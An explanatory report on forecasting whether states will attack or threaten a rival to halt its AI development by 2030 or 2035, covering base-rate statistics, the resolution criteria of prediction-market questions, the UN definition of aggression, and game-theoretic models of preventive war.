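# Would states use force to stop a rival's AI development? Historical base rates and forecasts for 2030 and 2035

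## Background: the AI rivalry and how base rates are used

Forecasts about the use of force over artificial intelligence estimate the probability that one state will attack another, or threaten to, to slow or stop its progress in AI. They usually run to a fixed date, most often 2030 or 2035. The most important states in these forecasts are the United States and China, which lead the field. Advanced AI is too new to have much of a record, so forecasters start with how often governments have attacked rivals over other dangerous technologies, especially nuclear weapons, and then adjust that rate.

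### The rivalry over AI

Governments treat advanced AI as a source of national power because the same models can write software, find weaknesses in computer networks, speed up research and help plan military operations. A state with a large lead in these abilities might turn it into wealth and weapons before others caught up. Much of the strategic debate concerns systems more advanced than today's: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed people in all strategically important fields. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose influence through AGI.

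The US government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 begins by claiming that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Its introduction says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain "broad economic and military benefits" (reprinted with comments in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025). In the same document, President Trump wrote that breakthroughs in AI and similar fields could "reshape the global balance of power" (quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*). China has had a national plan for AI leadership since 2017, according to an American trade group's statement in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Such documents are weak evidence of what AI will do for a country, but they are better evidence of what leaders believe, or want others to think they believe,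 and leaders' beliefs shape their decisions about using force.

The United States is ahead of China in AI capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single capability score. By that score, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a shorter lag for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best one on 3 December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public American model had reached 93 days earlier.

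The three measurements use different tests and different models, so the fall from eight months to three is not good evidence of a closing gap. Raschka also compared only public models, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag also depends on the skill being tested. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, 41 known flaws in a web browser's engine and asked it to build working attacks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, an attack that can run any code on the target. The most capable American models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The American lead in hacking, which has obvious military uses, was large in July 2026.

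China has stayed this close with fewer of the best chips. DW (2026) reports that American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier AI, while US restrictions on high-end chips have pushed Chinese firms towards cheaper open models built on "good enough" technology. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) argues that this openness lets China work near the frontier despite its shortage of compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models).

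Compute is also the part of an AI programme that an outsider can see. Algorithms and trained models are information, and researchers can move, but a large AI data centre is a campus of warehouse-sized halls with its own substations and cooling plant. The biggest draw as much electricity as a city. Builders need land, permits and grid connections, and commercial satellites can photograph the site. People who imagine a physical attack on a rival's AI programme therefore tend to picture its data centres as the target.

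An attack to stop a rival's AI development would normally be a preventive strike, which a state makes to keep a rival from becoming more dangerous later, even though the rival is not about to attack. A state makes a pre-emptive strike because it believes the enemy is about to attack.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters start from it, then adjust for what is special about the current case. For example, if a river flooded a town's streets in 4 of the past 80 years, someone who knows nothing else should put the chance of a flood next year near 5%. News of a wet winter may then raise that estimate. Without the count, people tend to start from how vividly they remember the last flood, which is a poor guide to how often floods happen.

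The set of past cases is called the reference class, and a different set gives a different base rate. Suppose the town is one of ten on the river, and the ten had 16 floods in total over 80 years. That is 16 floods in 800 town-years, or 2% a year for a typical town. Now suppose loggers cleared the hills upstream 20 years ago, and three of the first town's four floods came afterwards. Counting only the years since the clearing gives 3 floods in 20 years, or 15% a year. All of these rates are correctly calculated from accurate records. To choose among them, a forecaster has to judge what causes floods and how far to trust a count as small as three.

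How a base rate can be used also depends on its denominator. A flood rate of 2% per town-year is the chance that one typical town floods in a given year. The chance that at least one of the ten towns floods is higher. Similarly, the chance that one named government attacks one named rival is smaller than the chance that any government attacks another. To estimate the chance of an attack on any weapons programme in a given year, a forecaster needs to multiply the yearly rate per programme by the number of programmes.

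### From a yearly rate to a probability

Most questions run for several years, so the forecaster has to turn a yearly rate into a probability over the whole period. The yearly rate, r, is the expected number of events per year. If r stays constant and events occur independently, the probability of at least one event in T years is

1 − exp(−rT)

where exp is the exponential function. The reasoning goes through the chance that nothing happens. Cut the T years into a large number n of short slices. Each slice has a chance of about rT/n of containing an event, so the chance that every slice stays empty is (1 − rT/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get shorter this product approaches exp(−rT), and whatever remains is the chance of one event or more.

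Four floods in 80 years give a rate r of 0.05 per year. From 5 December 2026, there are about 3.07 years to 1 January 2030 and 8.07 years to 1 January 2035. For 2030, rT is 0.154 and the formula gives about 14%; for 2035, rT is 0.404 and it gives about 33%. Multiplying the rate by the years would give 15% and 40%, but those are expected numbers of floods. They overstate the chance of at least one flood because a period with two floods counts twice. The error is trivial for rare events and grows with the rate.

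The choice of reference class matters far more than this correction, as the invented river shows:

| Reference class | Yearly rate | At least one by 1 January 2030 | At least one by 1 January 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town, all 80 years (4 floods) | 0.05 | 14% | 33% |
| All ten towns, 800 town-years (16 floods) | 0.02 | 6% | 15% |
| The town since the logging, 20 years (3 floods) | 0.15 | 37% | 70% |

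Every row describes the same town and river, but two careful people's estimates for the nearer date could differ by a factor of six without either making a math error.

### When nothing has happened yet

Another invented town has 80 years of records and no flood. The naive rate is 0 in 80, so the formula gives a probability of zero for any period. That cannot be right, because a town that floods on average once in 200 years would very often go 80 years without a flood. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, deals with events that could happen but have not yet appeared in the data. Its examples include an airline that has never had a fatality and a vaccine trial without major side effects.

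A record with no events rules out only high rates. If the yearly rate were 3/80, or 0.0375, the chance of 80 years without an event would be exp(−3), about 5%. This is an example of what statisticians call the rule of three: after t years without an event, rates up to about 3/t remain plausible. For the dry town, that upper limit implies an 11% chance of an event by 2030 and 26% by 2035.

For a best guess rather than an upper limit, many statisticians use the Jeffreys rule, which adds half an event to the observed count. The rule comes from Bayesian statistics, in which one starts with a spread of possible values (the prior) and reweights them using the data. If m is the expected number of events over the whole record, the Jeffreys prior gives each value of m a weight proportional to 1/√m. The probability of seeing n events is proportional to mⁿ exp(−m), and multiplying the two produces a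 new spread whose average is n + 0.5. Barentsen, Arlt and Fröhlich (2011), in *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference*, recommend the rule for astronomers who have seen few or no meteors.

Half an event in 80 years is a yearly rate of 0.00625, which the formula converts to a probability of about 2% by 1 January 2030 and about 5% by 1 January 2035. These figures depend entirely on the added half event, because there are no floods on record. With four floods on record, adding the half event would raise the 2030 figure only from 14% to 16%. A forecaster who started with equal weight on every rate would add a full event instead, and report 4% and 10%.

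The rule works poorly when the record is short. A settlement founded four years ago that has never flooded is assigned half a flood in four years, or 0.125 a year, which gives a 32% chance of a flood by 2030 and 64% by 2035. These figures are high partly because the rule treats an uncertain rate as known. Averaging over the whole spread of possible rates lowers them to 25% and 42%, which are still high, almost entirely because of the prior. In *Zero failure data*, a study of equipment that has never failed, Atwood and Vaurio (2014) class estimates from the Jeffreys prior as pessimistic and note that data from similar equipment often give more accurate results. For the settlement, the similar data would come from other towns on the river. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* likewise advises being candid rather than conservative and using all the information available.

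Rivalry over frontier AI is recent, so its record is too short to give a reliable base rate. Counting 80 years without an attack over AI would be misleading, because for most of that time no state had an AI programme worth attacking. This is the main reason for borrowing cases from nuclear history, and it makes the similarity between the two technologies important to the forecast.

### Where the formulas can mislead

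A constant rate is a strong assumption. In the first town, logging upstream raised the flood risk, so the 80-year average understated the present danger. A new dam would have made the average overstate it. In international politics, the rate presumably changes with the weapons available, the governments in office and how threatened they feel, so a long-run average may not describe any particular year well.

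The assumption of independence fails just as easily. Neighbouring towns flood together, so treating them as independent overstates the chance that at least one of the ten will flood by 2030. Ten towns at 0.02 floods a year each have 0.2 floods a year in total, and the formula gives 46%. If all 16 floods fell in the same four wet springs, only four years in 80 had a flood, and the right figure is 14%. Attacks between states cluster in the same way, because one war can contain several raids on the same programme. Counting each raid separately raises the rate, so an estimate of the chance of at least one attack should usually count wars or campaigns.

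The reference class also has to be well chosen, and no formula can check that. If the class is too narrow, it may have only two or three cases, so one more event would change the rate drastically. A class that is too wide includes many cases that have little to do with the question. A sensible forecaster tries several classes and checks how much the rates differ.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another event happens. Suppose heavy snow falls in the hills one winter in five, and the town floods after 20% of snowy winters and 1.25% of the others. The overall chance of a flood in a year is then 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1.25%, or 5%. Headlines of "20%" and "5%" could both be correct for the same town in the same year, because the first figure assumes heavy snow and the second does not.

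The distinction between conditional and unconditional forecasts matters for AI because forecasters sometimes estimate the chance of an attack assuming that AGI is near. For example, someone might think there is a 25% chance that AGI will be near by some date, a 10% chance of an attack if it is, and a 1% chance if it is not. That person's overall probability of an attack is a little over 3%. The 10% and the 3% are consistent, so a reader who compares one person's conditional figure with another's unconditional one may see a disagreement where there is none.

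## What counts as using force over AI development

Two forecasts of "an attack over AI" can also differ because they describe different events. Every forecasting question has resolution criteria, the written rules that determine whether the answer is yes or no. According to *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, forecasters can be right about what happens and still lose on a technicality, and this is common enough that traders have a derogatory term for the people it happens to.

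### The Metaculus question

The most direct question on the subject, number 31331 on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolves yes if one nation state commits or threatens an act of aggression against another before 1 January 2030 "explicitly due to the target nation state's real or supposed AI capability advances". *AI Warning Signs*, a copy of the question on the play-money betting site Manifold, gives the same criteria with six clauses of fine print.

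The criteria define "advances" broadly, to include technical breakthroughs, large purchases of compute and even the intention to build up capacity. The advances need not be real or involve the target's government, so an attack over a breakthrough that turned out to be a bluff would qualify, as would one over a private company's data centre. The criteria don't require a capabilities race, although the title mentions one, so an attack made out of fear by a state with no AI programme of its own could also qualify.

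Either of two very different events would resolve the question yes, and a single speech by a president could be enough, even without an attack. The probability of a yes is therefore at least as high as the probability of an attack, and it could be several times higher, so it is a mistake to read it as the chance of war.

### The UN definition of aggression

The fine print takes its definition of "aggression" from Resolution 3314, the UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974). Article 1 defines aggression as "the use of armed force by a State" against another state's sovereignty, territory or political independence, or in any other way that breaches the UN Charter. Article 3 lists examples, including invasion, bombardment, a blockade of ports and an attack on another state's armed forces. Bombardment plainly includes an air raid on a data centre, whoever owns the building. A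 state also commits aggression if it lets an ally attack a third country from its territory, or if it sends mercenaries to carry out attacks of similar gravity.

The definition excludes economic pressure because it involves no armed force. American restrictions on chip sales to China are openly meant to hold back Chinese AI, but they could not resolve the question as "yes", no matter how much harm they did. Spying and hiring away engineers don't count either.

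Force is not aggression if the UN Charter permits it, as it does for self-defence and action authorised by the Security Council. Under Article 2 of the UN Definition of Aggression, the first use of force in breach of the Charter is prima facie evidence of aggression, which stands unless rebutted. A government that bombed a rival's data centre would probably claim self-defence, but that is hard to argue for a preventive strike because the rival was not about to attack. Under Article 5, no political, economic or military consideration can justify aggression, so even a sincere fear of superintelligence would not justify such a strike.

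The definition is hard to apply. In *Definition of Aggression*, a 2008 legal note for the UN, Wilmshurst recounts that an expert who worked on an earlier attempt at a definition thought aggression "by its very essence, is not susceptible of definition". The note also reports that the Security Council has scarcely ever used the current definition. The United States and China can each veto the council's resolutions, so a forecasting site that waited for an official finding would almost never resolve the question yes. Its staff would have to apply the text themselves and decide which acts are too minor to count, because Article 2 lets the council disregard acts that lack "sufficient gravity" but gives no threshold. A single drone that damaged a data centre's fence might or might not count.

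### Threats and stated reasons

The UN definition omits threats, so Metaculus supplies its own rules for them. The threat must come from someone who can make it credibly, such as a head of state, senior cabinet member or military leader. Opposition politicians, junior diplomats and newspapers don't count. The threat can be direct or conditional, but not purely hypothetical or defensive. The question would resolve yes if a defence minister said "Shut down that training run by March or we will bomb the site". A statement that the country would have to act if it ever thought a rival was close to superintelligence would not count, nor would a promise to hit back if attacked.

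Deterrent warnings are borderline cases. The Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) thesis holds that great powers will sabotage or attack any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. A government that believed this might issue a standing warning such as, "If any country makes such a bid, we will stop it." Readers could take this as a conditional threat (give up the bid or we attack) or as a hypothetical. "Stop it" might also mean a cyberattack or sanctions. Governments could easily issue such warnings years before any attack, so a good part of the forecast depends on how Metaculus would interpret them.

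For a threat or an attack to count, someone must explicitly link it to AI, but the fine print of the Metaculus question doesn't specify who. A public announcement would qualify, and a leaked order might. A Manifold question about terrorism against OpenAI, the American AI company, is stricter and requires the attackers themselves to state that OpenAI was their target. Governments sometimes reveal their reasons decades later, when archives open, which would be after the Metaculus question has closed.

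### Questions about data centres

Several other questions concern attacks on data centres, and they drop the state attacker, the motive or both.

Manifold's *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?* counts attacks by anyone. It was inspired by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The title specifies opposition to AI development as the motive, but the description requires only an attack on an "AI-aligned" data centre. The creator later commented that a mob wrecking the servers would count, but a lone gunman shooting at the building would not. An airstrike to enforce an international AI treaty would also count. The Metaculus question would exclude that airstrike if the Security Council had authorised it, because it would not be aggression. Because the Manifold title and description differ, traders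 argued in April 2026 over whether an airstrike on a university computing centre in Tehran counted, and the creator could not decide.

Manifold's *Will there be an airstrike on a datacenter before 2035?* does not require the attacker to have an AI-related motive. It excludes strikes that are part of an existing conflict in which the attacker hits "lots of things, including datacenters". The creator added this condition after a trader pointed to a damaged data centre in Ukraine. A strike would still count if the attacker bombed air defences first, provided that the data centre was the eventual target. One trader objected that an airstrike outside any wider conflict is hard to imagine. This is a good objection, since a state that wants to bomb a well-defended rival will usually have to start a war.

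The attacker's identity matters even less in Manifold's *Will a data centre hosting AI be physically attacked*, which runs to the end of 2029. To count, an attack must come with a manifesto or similar evidence that the attackers wanted to limit the "risks of AI", such as job losses or threats to privacy. A trader asked whether an attack to keep AI away from a tyrannical regime would qualify. That case is the closest to rivalry between states, but the criteria don't settle it.

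Manifold's *Will we actually see someone bomb an AI datacenter before 2027?* allows any attacker and any motive, but it requires an explosion at a site known mainly for AI. That rules out arson, cyberattacks and ordinary cloud data centres. Traders have put this question at 7% and the one about opposing AI development at 89%. The two questions differ in their rules as well as their deadlines, and both differences contribute to the gap.

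Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists two markets that are closer to the plain meaning of using force to stop AI. Both are on "a military operation to slow down AI development", one by 2030 and the other by 2035. Their titles specify both military action and a motive, so a threat alone would not count.

*AI safety forecasting questions* (Mathers, Leech, Yagudin and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier list of several hundred questions compiled for the funder Open Philanthropy. Its sections on militarisation and international relations have no questions about war or military operations over AI by 2030 or 2035. The militarisation section covers autonomous weapons, military spending on AI and whether the first developer of transformative AI would become a world government. The other has a single question, about whether scholars will think that AI has made geopolitics less stable.

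The nearest questions in the list are whether China will invade Taiwan by 2025, 2028 or 2033, and whether China, Russia or the United States will have, by 2030, 2035 or 2042, a written plan for destroying one of the others with AI. Mathers and colleagues included the Taiwan question because an invasion could cut the supply of AI chips. An invasion could therefore slow AI progress, and the plan would use AI as a weapon, but neither question is about a state attacking because a rival's AI is advancing.

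### Threats, sabotage, strikes and wars

People who talk about force over AI may have any of four events in mind:

- **A threat** is a statement that an attack will follow, usually unless the target does something.
- **A covert or cyber operation** is one in which a state hides its role or works through computer networks. It might steal a trained model, corrupt a training run or wreck a cooling system.
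- **A strike on an AI facility** is a physical attack on a data centre, chip factory or laboratory.
- **A war caused by AI rivalry** is sustained fighting that would not have broken out, or not when it did, without the competition over AI.

These categories overlap. Agents who blow up a substation to black out a data centre carry out both a covert operation and a strike, while hackers who copy a model carry out only a covert operation. A strike might be over in one night or begin a war. Two states could fight a war over AI at sea without damaging a data centre, and armies can destroy data centres in wars that have nothing to do with AI. A state can also threaten any of these actions without any of them following.

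Some of these events are subsets of others, which gives a check on forecasts. A state that openly strikes a rival's data centre to slow its AI has used armed force over AI, and any such use of force also meets the "act or threat" wording on Metaculus if it is unlawful and the reason is explicit. Someone who gives such a strike a 3% chance before 2030 therefore can't give the Metaculus question 2%. This check doesn't work between the Metaculus question and the data-centre questions, because a threat counts only for the Metaculus question, and an attack by a local mob could count only for some of the data-centre questions.

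Covert operations are the hardest to count. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique of MAIM, lists difficult attribution among the ways AI sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence. Forecasters can write rules for attribution. For example, a RAND Forecasting Initiative question about AI-assisted cyberattacks accepts credible attribution to a state or to a group with demonstrated ties to one. But the Metaculus question depends on the attacker's motive as well as its identity.

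### Four test cases

Suppose a government uses its navy to close a rival's ports and announces that they will reopen when the rival dismantles its largest AI data centre. The Metaculus question resolves yes because the UN definition lists port blockades and the government has stated its motive. If a coast guard stopped only ships carrying chips and called this a customs inspection, Metaculus would have to decide whether a coast guard belongs to the "armed forces" and whether partial closure is a blockade. A landlocked country would have a weaker case that it had been blockaded. Wilmshurst records that landlocked states wanted the clause to cover blocked routes to the sea, but got only a note saying that the definition did not justify such blocking.

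**A cyberattack that wrecks a data centre.** Hackers working for a state could switch off the cooling and burn out thousands of chips. The UN's 1974 definition of aggression predates this kind of attack, but Article 3 includes "the use of any weapons" against another state's territory, and destructive software is arguably a weapon. Article 4 also leaves the list of acts open, but gives the Security Council the job of adding to it. The attack would probably fail the test of motive anyway, because states that choose this method usually want to deny it. On Manifold, the attack would count towards the question about opposing AI development if the hackers meant to cause physical damage. The question about bombing an AI data centre before 2027 excludes all cyberattacks.

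Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and a trader on Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* raised the possibility of China invading Taiwan partly to slow American technology. Invasion is the first act listed in Article 3, and the definition uses "State" regardless of recognition or UN membership, so Taiwan's disputed status need not prevent an invasion from meeting the definition.

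A Chinese attack on Taiwan would probably not count, mainly because of the reason Beijing would give. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* notes that China regards Taiwan as its own territory and would go to war if the island declared independence, so Beijing would almost certainly cite sovereignty. Even a statement that mentioned chips might not be enough, because the advances have to be those of the state under attack, and China would be attacking Taiwan over American AI. The attack might count if China unexpectedly cited Taiwan's own growing compute, even alongside other reasons, or if it also attacked the United States and cited American AI.

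Whether AI rivalry caused a Taiwan war is a separate question, which depends on whether China would have invaded at that time anyway. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says there is a good chance that Xi Jinping will escalate over Taiwan before paying serious attention to AI, but allows that AI could change China's calculations. Forecasters therefore should not simply add the chance of a Taiwan war to the chance of force over AI. Some forecasting questions, however, count such a war's effects whatever its cause. Manifold's *Will any advanced AI chip fabs or their key supply chains* covers deliberate damage that sets production back by more than a month, and its creator would count a factory that China bombed because Taiwanese commanders were sheltering inside.

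**A strike that nobody explains.** Missiles destroy a large AI data centre in peacetime, and the attacker's government says nothing or calls the site a military headquarters. The Metaculus question would still resolve as no, even though every analyst might infer the real reason. This is the most troubling of the four results, because it is the event most people worry about. A panel of judges could fix the problem by ruling on the likely motive, but the answer would then depend on the judges. Mathers and colleagues proposed a "resolution council" for questions that need this sort of judgement.

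The table adds a fifth case, an ultimatum that nobody acts on. It assumes that each event happens before the relevant deadline.

| Event | Metaculus 31331 | Attack to oppose AI development | Airstrike before 2035 | Bombing before 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's ultimatum over a rival's AI, never carried out | Yes | No | No | No |
| Announced blockade to stop a rival's AI | Yes | No | No | No |
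| Denied cyberattack that burns out an AI data centre | No | Probably | No | No |
| Invasion of Taiwan, with sovereignty as the stated reason | Probably not | Only if the invader attacks a data centre to oppose AI | No | Only if a bomb or missile hits an AI data centre |
| Unexplained missile strike on an AI data centre in peacetime | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |

### Forecasts that assume a rival is near superintelligence

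The probability of force if a rival is close to superintelligence can be much higher than the overall probability, but there is a limit. If a forecaster gives a 3% chance of force overall and a 20% chance that a rival gets close, their conditional probability can be at most 15%, because 20% of 15% is already 3%. To defend a higher conditional figure, they would have to raise the 3% or lower the 20%.

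A forecast conditional on a rival being "close to superintelligence" needs resolution criteria for that condition, which is hard to measure from outside. A state would act on its own estimate of its rival's progress, which might be too high or too low. The Metaculus question allows for this by including "supposed" advances, but a conditional question that requires the rival to really be close would miss an attack based on a false alarm. It could also miss the most successful attacks, because a strike early enough to keep the rival from getting close would prevent the condition from being met. That strike would count towards the overall probability but not the conditional one.

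Other questions set their deadlines relative to a technical milestone. Metaculus lists "Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?" beside a related question by Aldred (2024). Comparing an answer to it with a forecast for 2030 requires another forecast of when AGI will arrive. The question also covers a world war with any cause.

### When "by 2030" ends

"By 2030" can mean by the start of 2030 or by its end. The Metaculus question has a deadline of 1 January 2030. Kendiukhov specifies the end of the year in the title of a market on an AI moratorium, but writes only "by 2030" and "by 2035" for the two markets on military operations.

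Counting from 5 December 2026, the later reading of "by 2030" gives a third more time. At 0.02 events a year, the rate for a typical town on the invented river, the later reading raises the chance of at least one event from 6% to 8% for "by 2030" and from 15% to 17% for "by 2035". The extra year could matter more if the danger is growing, because it would then be the most dangerous year in the forecast.

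## Why a state might attack before a rival grows stronger

### The puzzle of costly war

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by skipping the fighting and agreeing on roughly the outcome it would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, considers the central puzzle about war to be why wars keep happening even though they are costly. The theory of preventive war is one answer, for cases in which one state is growing stronger relative to another.

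Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, such as territory or influence over their neighbours. One is rising and the other is in relative decline. If they fought today, the rising state would have a 30% chance of winning. The winner would take everything, but the war would destroy 20% of the prize's value. On average, war would give the rising state 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 a year and the declining state 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Any peaceful split that gives the rising state between 0.24 and 0.44 is better for both of them than war.

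Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that rational states can miss such a bargain for two reasons. One is private information. A state usually knows its own strength better than its rival does and has reasons to exaggerate it, so the rival may offer too little. The other is the commitment problem. No court or police force can hold states to an agreement, so a bargain that both prefer to war can fail because one of them would later have a reason to break it. Other scholars had proposed a third reason, that some prizes, such as sacred sites, cannot be divided. Powell replies that both sides would still rather draw lots, with the same odds of winning as in the war, than fight. They may not do so because the loser might refuse to give up the prize, which is again a commitment problem.

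Shifting power makes this problem worse. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. Even a sincere government cannot bind its successors. If everything the rising state could give up today would not make up for the declining state's later losses, the declining state does better to fight while the odds still favour it.

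### Powell's condition for attack

Powell's model of this situation needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that the rising state would win a war fought now.
- Δ is the amount by which that probability grows next year. It then stays at p + Δ.
- d is the fraction of the prize that a war destroys for good.
- δ is the discount factor, the value today of a benefit worth 1 next year. It lies between 0 and 1, and patient governments have a δ close to 1.

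The whole prize, worth 1 every year for ever, has a present value of 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability 1 − p and then enjoys what is left of the prize. Fighting is therefore worth

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ)

If the declining state waits, the most it can get this year is the entire prize, worth 1. From next year on, the rising state could expect (p + Δ)(1 − d) a year from a war, so it will accept nothing less in a bargain. The declining state can keep only the remainder, and waiting is worth at most

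1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)]/(1 − δ)

The declining state attacks if the first expression is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

(1 − d)[1 − p + δ(p + Δ)] > 1

For very patient governments, δ is almost 1 and p cancels out. What remains is Powell's condition:

Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the war destroys. In the example above, suppose the rising state's chance of winning will jump from 30% to 70%, so that Δ is 0.4. If d is 0.2, the left side is 0.32, which is larger than 0.2, so a patient declining state attacks. It would get 0.56 a year by fighting, but soon only 0.44 by waiting. If war destroyed 30% of the prize instead, it would get 0.49 by fighting and 0.51 by waiting, so it would not attack.

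The condition gets much harder to meet as war becomes more destructive. Δ must exceed 0.25 if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and 0.5 if it would destroy a third. If war would destroy half, Δ would have to exceed 1. A change in a probability can't be that large, so in this model no shift in power could justify such a war.

The decision to attack also depends on how patient the government is and how quickly power shifts. A government that valued next year's benefits at only 70% of this year's would not attack in the first example, because it would prefer a generous settlement today. If the same gain of 0.4 came in ten yearly steps of 0.04, no single step would meet the condition, and the rising state could compensate its rival along the way. Powell therefore attributes preventive wars to shifts in power that are both large and rapid.

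The same reasoning covers pre-emptive attacks. Suppose striking first raises either side's chance of winning by f, and being struck first lowers it by f. A state that holds back then risks giving its rival that advantage. If war destroys a share d of the prize, no peaceful split is safe from attack when 2f(1 − d) > d. For a war that destroys a fifth of the prize, this holds when f is above 0.125.

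Powell also describes a motive for war that does not require the balance of power to shift. Deterring a dangerous rival costs money every year, and a government may prefer fighting one war to paying indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower apparently thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that the cost of doing so permanently would "drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

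### A rule of thumb for attack

Powell's rising state is certain to grow stronger. A weapons programme might fail, or take decades. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model a state that already has a new weapon and a rival that has a chance λ of getting it each year. The first state would win a war with probability w today, and that probability would fall by s if the rival got the weapon. War would cost the first state c₁ a year for ever, and the rival c₂. Rearranged, their condition for war is

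λ × δ/(1 − δ) × (s − c₁ − c₂) > 1 − w + c₁

The first state will attack only if the shift in power s exceeds the combined cost of war, whatever the value of λ. Suppose w is 0.8, s is 0.3, each side's cost is 0.05 and δ is 0.9. The first state then attacks if its rival's chance of success is above about 14% a year and tolerates the programme otherwise. Even a very dangerous weapon will therefore not lead to an attack if the rival seems unlikely to get it soon.

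In both models, war settles the rivalry for good, but an air raid rarely does. Bas and Coe note that a limited attack would presumably be less destructive than a full war but might have to be repeated. Allowing for this gives a rule of thumb. An attack pays when

chance the programme succeeds × share of the loss a strike averts × size of the loss > cost of war

The cost of war includes retaliation and escalation as well as the strike itself. When the first two factors are 1, the rule matches Powell's condition, with Δ(1 − d) as the loss and d as the cost. The share of the loss that a strike averts depends largely on how fast the target can rebuild. If a rival's success would give it an advantage for ten years, a strike that delays that success by two years averts about a fifth of the loss.

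In two invented cases, 100 stands for everything the attacking government wants to protect. In the first, the target is weak. Its programme has a 50% chance of success, and success would mean a loss of 30 for the attacker. A strike would avert 40% of the expected loss, so its expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.4 × 30, or 6. This exceeds the loss of 2 from downed aircraft, rocket attacks and diplomatic damage, so the attacker gains by striking.

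In the second case, the target has nuclear weapons but its programme is otherwise the same. The strike needs a larger force and provokes heavier conventional retaliation, which together count as a loss of 5. It also carries a 10% chance of a nuclear war, which would add a loss of 100. The expected loss is 15 and the benefit is still 6, so the strike is not worthwhile. It would be worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear war were below 1%.

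| | Weak target | Nuclear-armed target | Nuclear-armed target, greater fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the programme succeeds | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Share of the loss averted | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Size of the loss | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| Expected benefit | 6 | 6 | 28.8 |
| Expected cost | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| Does the strike pay? | Yes | No | Yes |

As the last column shows, a government could rationally accept a 10% risk of nuclear war if it felt almost sure that its rival would succeed and expected to lose most of what it values as a result. The strike would also have to do enough lasting damage to avert at least about 21% of that loss.

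The rule compares an attack with doing nothing. A government could also use sanctions or sabotage, negotiate, or pursue a weapons programme of its own, and any of these may be better than an attack, even when an attack is better than doing nothing.

### Programmes that a rival can see

The weak target in the first case would be foolish to start its programme if it knew it would be caught, because it would pay for the programme, lose much of it in a strike and suffer the damage of the attack. Debs and Monteiro (2014) start from this point in *Known Unknowns*. Earlier theorists attributed preventive wars to shifts in power that nobody chooses, such as those caused by faster economic growth. Debs and Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government can decide not to make. When rivals can see that decision perfectly, the threat of a preventive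 war deters the investment, so no war occurs.

This kind of deterrence requires a believable threat. If a strike would leave the attacker worse off, as with the nuclear-armed target, the rival can build openly without expecting an attack. Complete transparency therefore leads to peace in both hypothetical cases, but only the weak target gives up its programme.

Secrecy removes this stability. If the rival never built, the other state would have no reason to attack, so the rival would be tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapon only once it was finished. If the rival always built, the other state would attack, and building would not be worthwhile. Bas and Coe note that such models can have outcomes in which both sides behave unpredictably, with the rival sometimes building and the other state sometimes attacking.

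A state may therefore strike without conclusive evidence. In the weak-target case, a strike gains the attacker 6 if the programme exists and 0 if it doesn't, and the attacker loses 2 either way. Attacking is worthwhile if the government thinks the chance that the programme exists is above one in three. At that threshold, two strikes in three would hit a country that had no programme.

### How intelligence affects timing

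Bas and Coe (2012) show that a state that knows about a rival's programme can gain by waiting to attack if the rival's chance of success is low at first and grows over time. Each year of delay postpones the damage of war, but the rival may succeed sooner than expected. They suggest this is one reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. American intelligence thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

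If a state waits to attack, its rival has a reason to hide its progress, even if everyone knows about the programme, because a state that could see every step could strike just before the last one. When it can't see any of that progress, its estimate of when the rival will succeed has to cover many years, and success may never look imminent enough to justify a war.

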